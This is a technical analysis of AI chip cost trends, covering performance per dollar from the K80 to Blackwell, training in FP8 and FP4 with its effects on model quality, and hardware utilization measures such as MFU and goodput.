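Both analyses used 32-bit performance, which makes it easy to compare chips over a long period but leaves out most of what a modern AI chip can do. The H100, for example, is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit work on its Tensor Cores as in ordinary 32-bit work. A 32-bit comparison can also rank chips in the wrong order. In 2023, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer card, offered the most 32-bit performance per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090, using 4-bit integers, offered about 10 times as much performance per dollar as the Radeon.

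The 41% growth rate from Del Sozzo and colleagues is a closer match for frontier training, which uses data-center chips and their Tensor Cores. They compare it with 30% a year at 16 bits from Epoch AI's hardware data. Epoch AI's data covers about 170 devices, many of them rarely used for AI, and Epoch AI analyzes Tensor Cores separately from ordinary cores.

The 41% figure relies on launch prices, which may not match what buyers paid, because Nvidia rarely publishes official prices for its best chips and large buyers negotiate. A third of the GPUs had no usable price. GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the trend uses their 32-bit speed instead and therefore includes a one-time gain from the switch to 16 bits.

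All of these rates are well below the gap's 1.75x annual growth. They cover most of the years used to calculate that figure, which uses cost data through 2023.

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A trend fitted to chip models counts each model equally, whether customers bought a thousand or a million. In 2026, Epoch AI published a study that gives more weight to the chips on which buyers spent more. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it uses the formula:

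Performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on those chips

The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. To put different number formats on one scale, it multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second therefore counts the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations.

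Most chips have a single price, based on what buyers paid when the chip began to ship in volume. The exception is the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Google's and Amazon's chips look especially cheap in these data because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners.

Adjusted for bit width and inflation, performance per dollar grew 49% a year (90% CI 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, it grew 45% a year.

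The growth was very uneven. It was about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The quarterly figures give these averages:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0% |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 20% |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | 60% |
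| 2025 Q4 | 2.33 | 79% |

A single growth rate describes this series poorly. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold in the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, or about 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper, at 49% a year, because nearly all the growth came in the second half of the period. By the end of 2025, when Blackwell already accounted for most spending, growth had slowed to less than 3% in the last quarter.

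Sales to China also affected the timing. Nvidia designed the H20 mainly to comply with US export rules, and it offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average for the last quarter of 2024 would have been 1.40 instead of 1.29. Frontier developers in the United States had no reason to buy it, so their performance per dollar probably improved a little earlier than the average.

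Epoch AI also compares the GB300, the rack version of the B300, with the P100 in 2016. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but has roughly 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times higher. That is again growth of about 49% a year, over nine years.

Part of the 200-fold gain depends on 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, the B300 is about 118 times as fast as the P100. With the same 5.5-fold price increase, performance per dollar rose 21-fold, or 41% a year, the same rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

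The 5.5-fold price increase looks odd given Epoch AI's earlier finding that the older H100 cost six times as much as the P100, so the two comparisons must use different prices. Epoch AI sometimes divides the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, while the 2026 study uses only the price of the chip or module.

### Why progress comes in steps

A chip's specifications don't change after its release, so its performance per dollar can improve only through price cuts. These have been modest. The H100's price fell 13% from 2023 to 2025, while the GB200 offered 76% more performance per dollar than the H100, even at the H100's reduced price. Average performance per dollar stays nearly flat while one generation dominates sales, then climbs as buyers move to the next one.

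How much a new chip improves performance per dollar depends on its price as well as its speed. The H100's peak 16-bit performance is 3.2 times the A100's, but in early 2023 it offered only about 1.27 times as much performance per dollar in Epoch AI's data, which implies that it cost about 2.5 times as much.

Patel and Nishball attribute most of that price increase to Nvidia's margin. They found that the A100 was a better value than the H100 for inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, because bandwidth had improved less than peak performance. They used the A100's lowest price, from the third quarter of 2022, which made the H100 look worse. Developers still bought H100s because training benefits more than inference from higher peak performance.

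They expected Blackwell to be different because Nvidia faced more competition from AMD, Intel, the cloud companies' own chips and the many H100s already in use. Epoch AI's data support this. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the H100's peak performance and 76% more performance per dollar, which implies a price only about 1.4 times as high.

The gain from moving to the GB200 was even larger for a developer that had last bought chips in early 2023, when H100s were more expensive. By late 2024, that developer could get 2.15 times as much performance per dollar. The new chip accounted for a factor of about 1.9, and the fall in the H100's inflation-adjusted price accounted for the rest.

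These are purchase dates, and training runs follow later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 of the largest AI computing clusters. The H100 came out in 2022 but did not account for more than half of the performance in that dataset until July 2024.

The delay was also long for Blackwell. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the GB200. Its software was immature, and the connections between its GPUs were unreliable. Yet Blackwell had already accounted for 60% of chip spending in the second quarter of that year. Blackwell arrived too late to explain any of the 1.75x gap, and it could lower the cost of frontier training only once developers had the racks working.

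### Does the gain survive in the cost of the whole system?

If servers, networks, electricity and buildings grew more expensive along with the chip, a developer would gain less than the chip price suggests. SemiAnalysis estimates the full cost of owning a chip for an hour, including the hardware, electricity and data center. For a large cloud company in July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB200 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* gives $1.17 for an H100 and $1.86 for a GB200. The GB200 therefore costs 1.59 times as much per hour and has 2.53 times the 16-bit peak:

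2.53 ÷ 1.59 = 1.59 times as much peak performance per dollar

In August 2025, Patel and Nishball put the purchase cost of a server with eight H100s at about $190,000, or $250,000 with storage and networking. They put a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with storage and networking.

| Cost measure | H100 | GB200 | Cost ratio | Gain in 16-bit peak per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
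| Chip price, 2025 | $26,000 | about $37,000 (implied) | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| Server or rack, per GPU | $23,750 | $43,100 | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| Server or rack with storage and network, per GPU | $31,250 | $54,200 | 1.7x | 1.5x |
| Ownership per hour, July 2026 | $1.17 | $1.86 | 1.6x | 1.6x |

Performance per dollar still improves from the H100 to Blackwell, but by 1.4–1.6x instead of 1.8x. One reason may be that Epoch AI's H100 price is higher than what the largest buyers paid, which would make the 1.8x gain too large. Epoch AI uses $26,000 for the chip alone, while a large cloud company paid $23,750 for the chip and its share of a server.

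The table compares both chips at about the same date, which is the comparison a developer needs when choosing between them. It understates progress over time because H100s cost more in 2023.

The GB300 offers less 16-bit performance per dollar than the GB200. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that it costs $2.36 an hour to own, compared with $1.84 for a GB200, although its 16-bit peak is about the same. Adjusted for bit width, the B300 has 3.5 times the H100's peak at twice the hourly cost, or about 1.75 times the performance per dollar. Epoch AI's chip prices gave a figure of 2.3 times.

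Each new generation of chips costs more per hour, so it makes training cheaper only if its speed rises by more than its hourly cost. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, costs $3.57 per GPU-hour. A training run would have to go 1.94 times as fast on Vera Rubin as on a GB200 to cost the same.

Inference benchmarks can show much larger gains. SemiAnalysis found that, at one common speed setting, running DeepSeek R1 cost $1.21 per million tokens on H100s and $0.10 on GB200s, a 12-fold difference. A GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs closely enough to share a large model efficiently, while an H100 server connects only eight. The 12-fold difference is in the cost of serving users quickly, and it reflects differences in software and utilization as well as hardware.

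### A check on whole clusters

Pilz and colleagues' data on 57 clusters provide another check on the long-run trend. Each cluster was among the ten most powerful in the world when it began operating, between 2019 and March 2025. The hardware costs include processors and network switches and are in 2025 dollars.

| | Growth per year | 90% CI |
|---|---|---|
| Performance at 16 bits | 2.5x | 2.4x to 2.7x |
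| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.8x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Hardware cost | 1.9x | 1.8x to 2.1x |

Cluster performance per dollar grew 1.32x a year (2.5 ÷ 1.9), at the lower end of the estimates for chips. Hardware cost per chip grew about 1.2x a year (1.9 ÷ 1.6). Like the chip data, the cluster data therefore show that performance grew faster than price, with no sign that the rest of the system canceled the gain.

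The agreement between the cluster and chip trends is limited evidence because much of the cluster trend comes from the same kind of price data as the chip trends. Where an owner did not report a cluster's cost, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from chip prices with a formula adapted from Cottier and colleagues. The dataset also covers only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputer capacity and almost entirely predates Blackwell.

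Comparing individual clusters can give a very different result. Summit, a US government system, was the leading cluster in 2019 and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. The leader in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which cost an estimated $7 billion. Colossus had more than 50 times the performance for 35 times the cost, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.6-fold in six years. This may be partly because public projects often get larger discounts on hardware, which would have made Summit unusually cheap.

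## Lower-precision arithmetic

Ten years ago, developers trained mostly with 32-bit numbers. They then switched to 16 bits, many now use 8 bits for most of the arithmetic, and a few have begun to use 4. On a chip that supports the shorter format, each halving of the number of bits typically doubles peak FLOP/s, while the chip costs the same per hour.

### How a chip stores a number

Floating-point formats store numbers in base-2 scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. Some bits hold the exponent, which sets the rough size of the number, and the rest hold the fraction, which sets where it falls within that range. For example, 2.7 equals 1.35 × 2¹, so the exponent is 1 and the fraction bits hold the nearest available value to 0.35. The 1 before the decimal point isn't stored because nearly every number has it.

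| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.7000000 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2.699 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2.703 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.75 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2.5 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

More exponent bits give a wider range, and more fraction bits give less rounding. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has more exponent bits, so it keeps the range of FP32 and rounds more coarsely than FP16. FP8 comes in two versions, named after their numbers of exponent and fraction bits. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

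### Why shorter numbers are faster

A chip multiplies the fraction parts of two floating-point numbers much as people do long multiplication, multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other. Counting the leading 1, FP32 has 24 bits to multiply, so one multiplication takes 24 × 24 = 576 single-bit products. FP16 takes 121, BF16 takes 64, FP8 (E4M3) takes 16, and FP4 takes 4. Fewer products need a smaller multiplier, so more multipliers fit on the same area of silicon.

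Peak speed usually rises less than this count suggests, partly because the chip must still add up the products in a longer format and supply the multipliers with data. Shorter numbers also reduce the amount of data to move. MXFP8, a version of FP8, moves about half as many bytes as BF16 and doubles the peak speed of matrix multiplication on AMD's MI350 chips, according to *KOSMOS* (2026), a paper on GPU software.

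Nvidia's GB200 follows the same pattern, with FP8 twice as fast as BF16 and FP4 four times as fast. On the GB300, FP4 is six times as fast as BF16. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, a November 2026 post from an AI company that trains on this chip, lists peaks of 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s for BF16, 5 quadrillion for FP8 and 15 quadrillion for FP4. Halving the bits from 8 to 4 therefore triples the peak instead of doubling it, because Nvidia designed the chip around 4-bit arithmetic.

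### What keeps training stable

Training changes each weight in tiny steps, which short formats can round away. In BF16, the next number above 1 is 1.0078, so if a weight is 1 and an update adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1. After a thousand such updates, the weight should be 2 but is still 1. Developers therefore use mixed precision, in which the chip multiplies matrices in a short format but adds the updates to a master copy of the weights kept in FP32.

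Very small numbers can round to zero in FP16, where the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Many gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight, are smaller than that. Developers who train in FP16 therefore multiply the gradients by a large factor, then divide by it before updating the weights. This is rarely necessary in BF16, which has a wider range.

FP8 and FP4 need scale factors almost everywhere. Suppose the largest value in a block of numbers is 0.03. Dividing the block by a scale factor of 0.005 turns that value into 6, the largest FP4 number. A value of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.010 when the chip multiplies by the scale factor. But if the block also contains the value 3, the scale factor has to be 0.5, so 0.011 becomes 0.022 and rounds to zero.

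Smaller blocks limit the damage from such outliers. The 4-bit format MXFP4 gives each block of 32 values one scale factor, which must be a power of two. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 with a more precise scale factor and adds a second factor for the whole matrix. The block factors raise NVFP4's storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per value. Nvidia's H100 generation can multiply FP8 numbers but has no instruction that applies MXFP8's block factors. Blackwell added one, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) explains.

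Nvidia describes further safeguards in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). One is stochastic rounding, which rounds 2.2 up to 3 with a probability of 20% and down to 2 with a probability of 80%, so that the average is still 2.2. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and errors in the same direction add up over a long run. Another is to mix the values in a group before rounding, using a matrix operation called a Hadamard transform, so that no single outlier dominates. Nvidia also used the same block scaling for a weight matrix in both directions of the calculation, and kept about 15% of the network's main layers in BF16. When its researchers took away these measures one at a time partway through a run, the loss got worse each time. (Loss measures a model's prediction errors, and training tries to reduce it.)

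### From the K80 to the A100

The prices of four Nvidia GPUs show how much of the gain in performance per dollar came with the switch from 32 to 16 bits. Cottier and colleagues list these prices because they needed comparable GPUs to estimate the cost of Google's TPUs.

| GPU | Release | Price | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Dollars per trillion FLOP/s | Gain | Gain adjusted for bit width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
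| K80 | November 2014 | $5,000 | 8 (FP32) | $625 | | |
| P100 | June 2016 | $5,699 | 19 (FP16) | $300 | 2.1x | 1.04x |
| V100 (32 GB) | March 2018 | $11,458 | 125 (FP16) | $92 | 3.3x | 3.3x |
| A100 | May 2020 | $15,000 | 312 (FP16) | $48 | 1.9x | 1.9x |

The price of a trillion FLOP/s fell 13-fold in 5.5 years, so performance per dollar grew 1.6x a year. Adjusted for bit width, the gain is only 6.5-fold, or 1.4x a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth since 2023 is also adjusted for bit width.

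Nearly all of the gain from the K80 to the P100 came from the shorter 16-bit format. The P100 does 32-bit arithmetic at half its 16-bit speed, so a buyer who needed 32 bits paid about $600 per trillion FLOP/s. By 2016 the K80's price had fallen to $3,700, or $463 per trillion FLOP/s, so the older chip was cheaper for 32-bit work.

The later gains came within FP16, so this accounting attributes none of them to lower precision. By the same accounting, the switch from 32 to 16 bits contributed a factor of 2 to the 13-fold gain, or 27% on a logarithmic scale, and chip design and pricing contributed the rest.

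But the V100's large gain came from its Tensor Cores, which accept only 16-bit inputs. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the V100 peaks at 15.7 trillion FLOP/s and the A100 at 19.5 trillion. At the prices above, that is $730 and $769 per trillion FLOP/s, both worse than the K80. A developer who stuck to 32-bit arithmetic would have gotten no more FLOP/s per dollar after 5.5 years, which suggests that the whole 13-fold gain depended on using lower-precision numbers.

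Both accounts are defensible because the two changes depend on each other. Short number formats keep a Tensor Core's multipliers small, but arranging multipliers to work on whole matrices would save work in any format. The A100's Tensor Cores can also take 32-bit inputs, at half speed, by first rounding them to 19 bits. Lower precision therefore accounts for between about a quarter and all of the gain, depending on whether matrix units built for short formats count as precision or as chip design.

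The calculation uses only four chips and one price for each, so the annual rates are rough. It also includes gains from lower precision that the usual 32-bit trend leaves out. Cottier and colleagues note that one-time gains from lower precision and tensor formats would increase their depreciation rate, but they did not estimate by how much.

### Training in FP8

In 2024, Meta still trained its Llama 3 models in BF16. The best-known early model trained in FP8 is DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8, with one scale factor for each 128 × 128 block of weights and one for each group of 128 other values. In tests on two smaller models, the loss from FP8 training stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training.

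Nvidia used the same method for the FP8 baseline in its 2025 paper, which calls FP8 training widely adopted. Newer results also show little drop in quality. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model trained in FP8 from the first step with DeepSeek-V3's block sizes. Across five model sizes, FP8 raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.004, which would be about 0.1% of a loss of 3.

The speed gain is smaller than the doubling of peak performance because not everything runs in FP8. In Puro-2B, FP8 covers 72% of the computation. If that part ran twice as fast and the rest took as long as before, the speedup would be:

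1 ÷ (0.28 + 0.72 ÷ 2) = 1.6x

Converting numbers between formats takes time as well, and FP8 runs tend to achieve a lower share of their higher peak.

### Training in FP4

FP4 training is newer, and most of the evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. In a 2025 paper, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, its version of FP4, and compared it with the same model trained in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. Benchmark results were close. The NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for FP8. It did slightly better in math but worse in coding, where it scored 56.7% against 59.5%, a gap Nvidia suspects is partly noise.

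*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov et al., 2026) compared several FP4 methods and combined the best parts of each. The combined method reduced the loss gap, but an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4 became unstable after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of methods didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, so short tests can be misleading.

Nvidia says its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is the largest NVFP4 training run. The model has 550 billion weights, of which 55 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. A second full run in BF16 for comparison would have been very expensive, so Nvidia copied the model at three points during training, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss of the NVFP4 run was less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies.

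| Source | Weights | Training tokens | Format | Compared with | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | about 2.5% |
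| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | short switches to BF16 | under 0.4% |

The last result is encouraging but not directly comparable with the others, because the BF16 segments started from a model that had already trained in FP4 and covered only 0.4% as many tokens as the full run. They measure how much switching to BF16 lowers the loss, which may be less than training in BF16 from the start would have lowered it. The run also became unstable at one point, and switching to BF16 didn't fix it, so FP4 was probably not the cause.

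Nemotron 3 Ultra is large, but it is not at the frontier of training compute. At six FLOP per active weight per token, its pre-training took:

6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The FP4 training used about a third of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and about one seventy-fifth of that estimated for Grok 4. The results show that FP4 works at this scale, but not that it works for a run with 75 times the compute.

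Some models use FP4, but not for their training arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rounding some of a model's weights to FP4 during post-training, then converting them to FP8 for the calculations. This prepares the model to run cheaply after release but doesn't make those training calculations faster.

### From peak speed to training speed

Nvidia's 2025 paper is about accuracy and doesn't report how much faster the FP4 run was. Thinking Machines Lab reported speedups for Inkling 2 Small, which it trained on GB300s, where FP4 has three times the peak speed of FP8. Pre-training went 8% faster than it would have entirely in FP8, and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from trial and error, went 20% faster.

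One reason the gain was so small is that FP4 covered only part of the work. Training has a forward pass, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. Thinking Machines Lab kept the backward pass in FP8, where it was more worried about errors that all go in the same direction. The forward pass is about a third of the FLOP. If all of it had run three times as fast, the speedup would have been:

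1 ÷ (2/3 + 1/3 ÷ 3) = 1.29x

The model used FP4 only in its expert layers, the parts of the network that handle a selected share of the tokens. Faster arithmetic also exposed a bottleneck in communication between chips. A run would speed up by 8% if the work that took about a ninth of its time went three times as fast and the rest didn't change.

Nvidia's method does more of the work in FP4, including most of the backward pass, so it could gain more. Still, a large increase in peak FLOP/s can produce only a small increase in FLOP per dollar. A cost estimate that combines the FP4 peak with a typical utilization rate would overstate how much compute each dollar bought.

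### Whether an FP4 FLOP is the same as an FP32 FLOP

FLOP counts include every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. If lower precision makes each operation less useful for training, part of the growth in FLOP per dollar comes from counting in a smaller unit and does not represent more useful computation per dollar.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, tried to measure the loss of usefulness. They trained 465 small language models with 3 to 16 bits per number and found that lower precision acts like a reduction in the model's size. A model with N weights, trained with P bits throughout, behaves like a high-precision model with fewer weights:

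Effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The three factors account for rounding in the weights, the intermediate results and the attention calculation, which relates tokens to one another. The term in brackets falls quickly at low precision, but at high precision it is close to 1, so extra bits add almost nothing.

Kumar and colleagues then assumed that the cost of an operation is proportional to its number of bits:

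Cost = 6 × N × training tokens × P ÷ 16

Halving the bits halves the compute needed for each operation, which is worthwhile as long as the effective number of weights falls by less than half. The best precision, the one with the most effective weights per bit, came out at 7 to 8 bits regardless of the total compute budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times as large to reach the same loss. But if developers fix the model's size in advance and train it on more data, the best precision rises slowly with compute.

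These results support the move from 16 to 8 bits and suggest caution about 4, but the exact numbers may not apply to current methods. The main experiments used models with at most 220 million weights, with checks on models of up to 1.7 billion. Most experiments used integers instead of floating-point numbers, rounded values only in the forward pass, and judged quality only by loss. Kumar and colleagues also found that floating-point formats at around 4 bits did better than their formula predicted.

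Later work has kept the idea that lower precision acts like a smaller effective model. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) takes this approach and includes the scale factors in its count of bits. In their 2025 work on the training method Quartet, Castro and colleagues argued that FP4 can be the best choice for large language models. As Agrusa and colleagues summarize it, rounding in the forward pass makes the weights less efficient, while biased rounding in the backward pass makes the training data less efficient. How much efficiency a short format loses therefore depends on how a developer handles the rounding as well as on the number of bits.

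A FLOP can be more useful in one 4-bit format than in another. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have the same peak speed on Blackwell, but in a comparison in Nvidia's 2025 paper, an 8-billion-weight model needed 1.36 trillion tokens in MXFP4 to match the loss it reached with 1 trillion in NVFP4. The MXFP4 run therefore used 36% more FLOP for the same result.

The same comparison gives a rough way to convert the loss gaps in the table into extra training tokens. Closing a gap of about one percentage point took 36% more tokens. If that ratio holds elsewhere, which is uncertain, closing a gap of 0.8% to 1.2% would take 1.3 to 1.45 times as many tokens, and closing a gap of 0.4% would take about 1.13 times as many. An FP4 run four times as fast as BF16 would still reach the same loss in much less time. But a gap of only 0.25% would cancel an 8% speedup like the one at Thinking Machines Lab.

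Loss may also understate the harm from lower precision. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on invented biographies and controlled how often each fact appeared. Models trained with NVFP4 had to see a fact 1.32 times as often as those trained with BF16 to recall it equally well, although the final loss differed by only about 0.5%. When Lu and Zhang mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the ratio was 1.52 and the loss differed by about 2%. At equal loss, the ratio was still about 1.2 in both settings.

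The loss barely changes because rare facts carry little weight in an average over all tokens. Lu and Zhang attribute much of the extra harm to random rounding errors in the gradients, which displace useful signal in each update. Their main models had about 40 million weights, and they simulated FP4 on a consumer GPU. They also rounded every main layer, while Nvidia keeps some in BF16. Their adaptation of Nvidia's method closed 60% of the loss gap but only 42% of the gap in recall on the biographies. It is unknown whether the effect persists in models thousands of times larger.

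An FP4 FLOP is less useful for training than an FP32 FLOP, though current methods have narrowed the gap. Raw FLOP counts don't account for this difference. Adjusting for bit width overcorrects, because it treats a 16-bit operation as half as useful as a 32-bit one, when the evidence suggests they are almost equally useful.

Any loss in how much training a FLOP does at lower precision matters less for the measured gap of 1.75x a year than for later years. The cost data end in December 2023, when 16 bits was still standard, so the main change of format in that period was from 32 to 16 bits. A 16-bit operation is nearly as useful for training as a 32-bit one, and FP8 also seems to lose little. FP4 is the first format for which counting FLOP could noticeably overstate how much training a dollar buys.

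### How many halvings remain

A developer can switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic only once. The switch doubles peak performance in the year it happens and adds nothing to growth after that. Spread over the eight years of the cost data, one doubling equals growth of 1.09x a year. A trend line makes this single gain look like steady growth, but the growth won't continue unless developers move to an even shorter format.

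Developers have halved the length of the numbers used in training from 32 bits to 16 and from 16 to 8, and have begun moving from 8 to 4. Only two halvings would then remain, to 2 bits and to 1. A 2-bit format has at most four values and a 1-bit format has two, while FP4 has 15. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the larger model needed below 4 bits would cost more than the shorter numbers save. Models with 1-bit or 2-bit weights exist, but developers usually shorten only the weights and still multiply in a longer format, which makes the model cheaper to use but not to train.

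FLOP per dollar has doubled about every 15 months. A full switch from FP8 to FP4 would double peak throughput on GB200s, equal to about 15 months of growth at that rate, and triple it on GB300s, equal to about two years. Both figures assume that the whole run moves to FP4 and keeps the same utilization, and runs so far have fallen short of that.

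## Hardware utilization

A developer pays for every chip-hour regardless of how fast the chip runs, so running chips closer to peak performance raises FLOP per dollar. Reported utilization figures for large language models mostly fall between 20% and 55%, and some aren't comparable because developers count different operations.

### What counts as utilization

The standard measure is model FLOP utilization (MFU). It compares the FLOP that training requires with the FLOP the chips could have performed at peak speed in the same time. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token:

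MFU = 6 × weights × training tokens ÷ (chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

*Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for attention, which requires more computation when a model processes longer texts at once. For BLOOM, which processed 2,048 tokens at a time, the term adds only about 2%.

Hardware FLOP utilization counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard them and recalculate them when needed. This repeats the forward pass, and the chips perform 8 FLOP per weight and token instead of 6. Hardware utilization is then a third higher than MFU, although training goes no faster.

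Both measures usually cover only the time when training is running. Goodput is the share of total time spent on steps that contribute to the finished model, so it excludes time spent on breakdowns, restarts and lost work. FLOP per dollar depends on MFU multiplied by goodput, because the developer also pays for the hours when the cluster is down.

"GPU utilization" is a different measure from MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that GPU utilization can stay high while MFU drops, because a GPU can be reported as busy while it waits for data.

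### BLOOM's 48%

BigScience reported that BLOOM trained at about 150 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 384 A100s, which peak at 312 trillion:

150 ÷ 312 = 48%

Cottier and colleagues list this figure as model FLOP utilization, but it probably includes recomputation. BigScience's planning paper for the run, *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), equates 150 trillion hardware FLOP/s with about 100 trillion model FLOP/s. Subtracting a full recomputation of the forward pass from the 150 trillion gives a slightly higher 112 trillion, or 36% of peak.

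The totals for the whole run point the same way. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the model trained on 366 billion tokens in 1,082,990 GPU-hours:

6 × 176 billion × 366 billion = 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

1,082,990 × 3,600 × 312 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at peak

The ratio is 32%. Downtime accounts for some of the difference from 36%. The GPU-hour total also seems to include 32 spare GPUs, since 384 GPUs running for three and a half months would use only about 980,000 GPU-hours.

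Using the wrong measure of hardware utilization can distort an estimate of training compute. For example, multiplying BLOOM's GPU-hours by peak speed and a utilization of 48% gives 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about 50% too high.

### Where the rest of the speed goes

Even a GPU that does nothing but multiply large matrices runs below its peak speed. *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured 280 trillion FLOP/s on an A100, or 90% of peak, and cites an Nvidia result of 82% for the GH200, a chip from the H100 generation. One die of an AMD chip reached 65%.

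A real training run loses much more. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, reports how much time 4,096 Google TPU v3 chips spent on each kind of work.

| Work | Share of chip time |
|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices in the main layers | 51% |
| Recomputation | 17% |
| Idle pipeline stages | 9% |
| Attention | 8% |
| Communication between parts of the model | 7% |
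| Combining gradients and updating weights | 3% |
| Other | 5% |

Chips have to communicate during training because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Training takes about 20 bytes of memory per weight, so the 530 billion weights of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 2021 model from Microsoft and Nvidia, needed more than 10 terabytes. An A100 chip has at most 80 gigabytes. Developers therefore split each matrix across several chips, which must exchange partial results at every layer. Developers also run several copies of the model on different data and combine the gradients after each step.

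Splitting a matrix too finely also reduces speed, because chips are less efficient at small multiplications. In tests of a GPT-3-sized model, Patel and Nishball got better results by splitting each layer across four H100s than across all eight in a server.

Idle time appears when developers split a model by layers. Each group of chips handles some of the layers and passes its results on, like stations on an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first results reach it, and groups also wait as the line empties. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, give a formula for the share of time that the chips are busy:

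Busy share = batches ÷ (batches + stages − 1)

Megatron-Turing NLG was split into 35 pipeline stages. On 280 servers, eight copies of the model shared the 1,920 sequences in each step, so each copy processed 240. If the sequences went through one at a time, the chips would have been busy for 240 ÷ 274 = 88% of the time. On 420 servers, 12 copies processed 160 sequences each, and that share would have fallen to 160 ÷ 194 = 82%. Measured speed fell by 10%, from 126 to 113 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, so the extra idle time would explain a little over half of the loss. Processing more sequences per step would reduce the share of time the chips sit idle, but too large a batch can make the model worse.

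A GPU's computing units can sit idle while it copies data to or from memory, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. For example, a program that adds two sets of numbers and then compares the result with a third may write the sum to memory and read it back before comparing. Fusing the two operations avoids this copying by keeping the sum on the chip.

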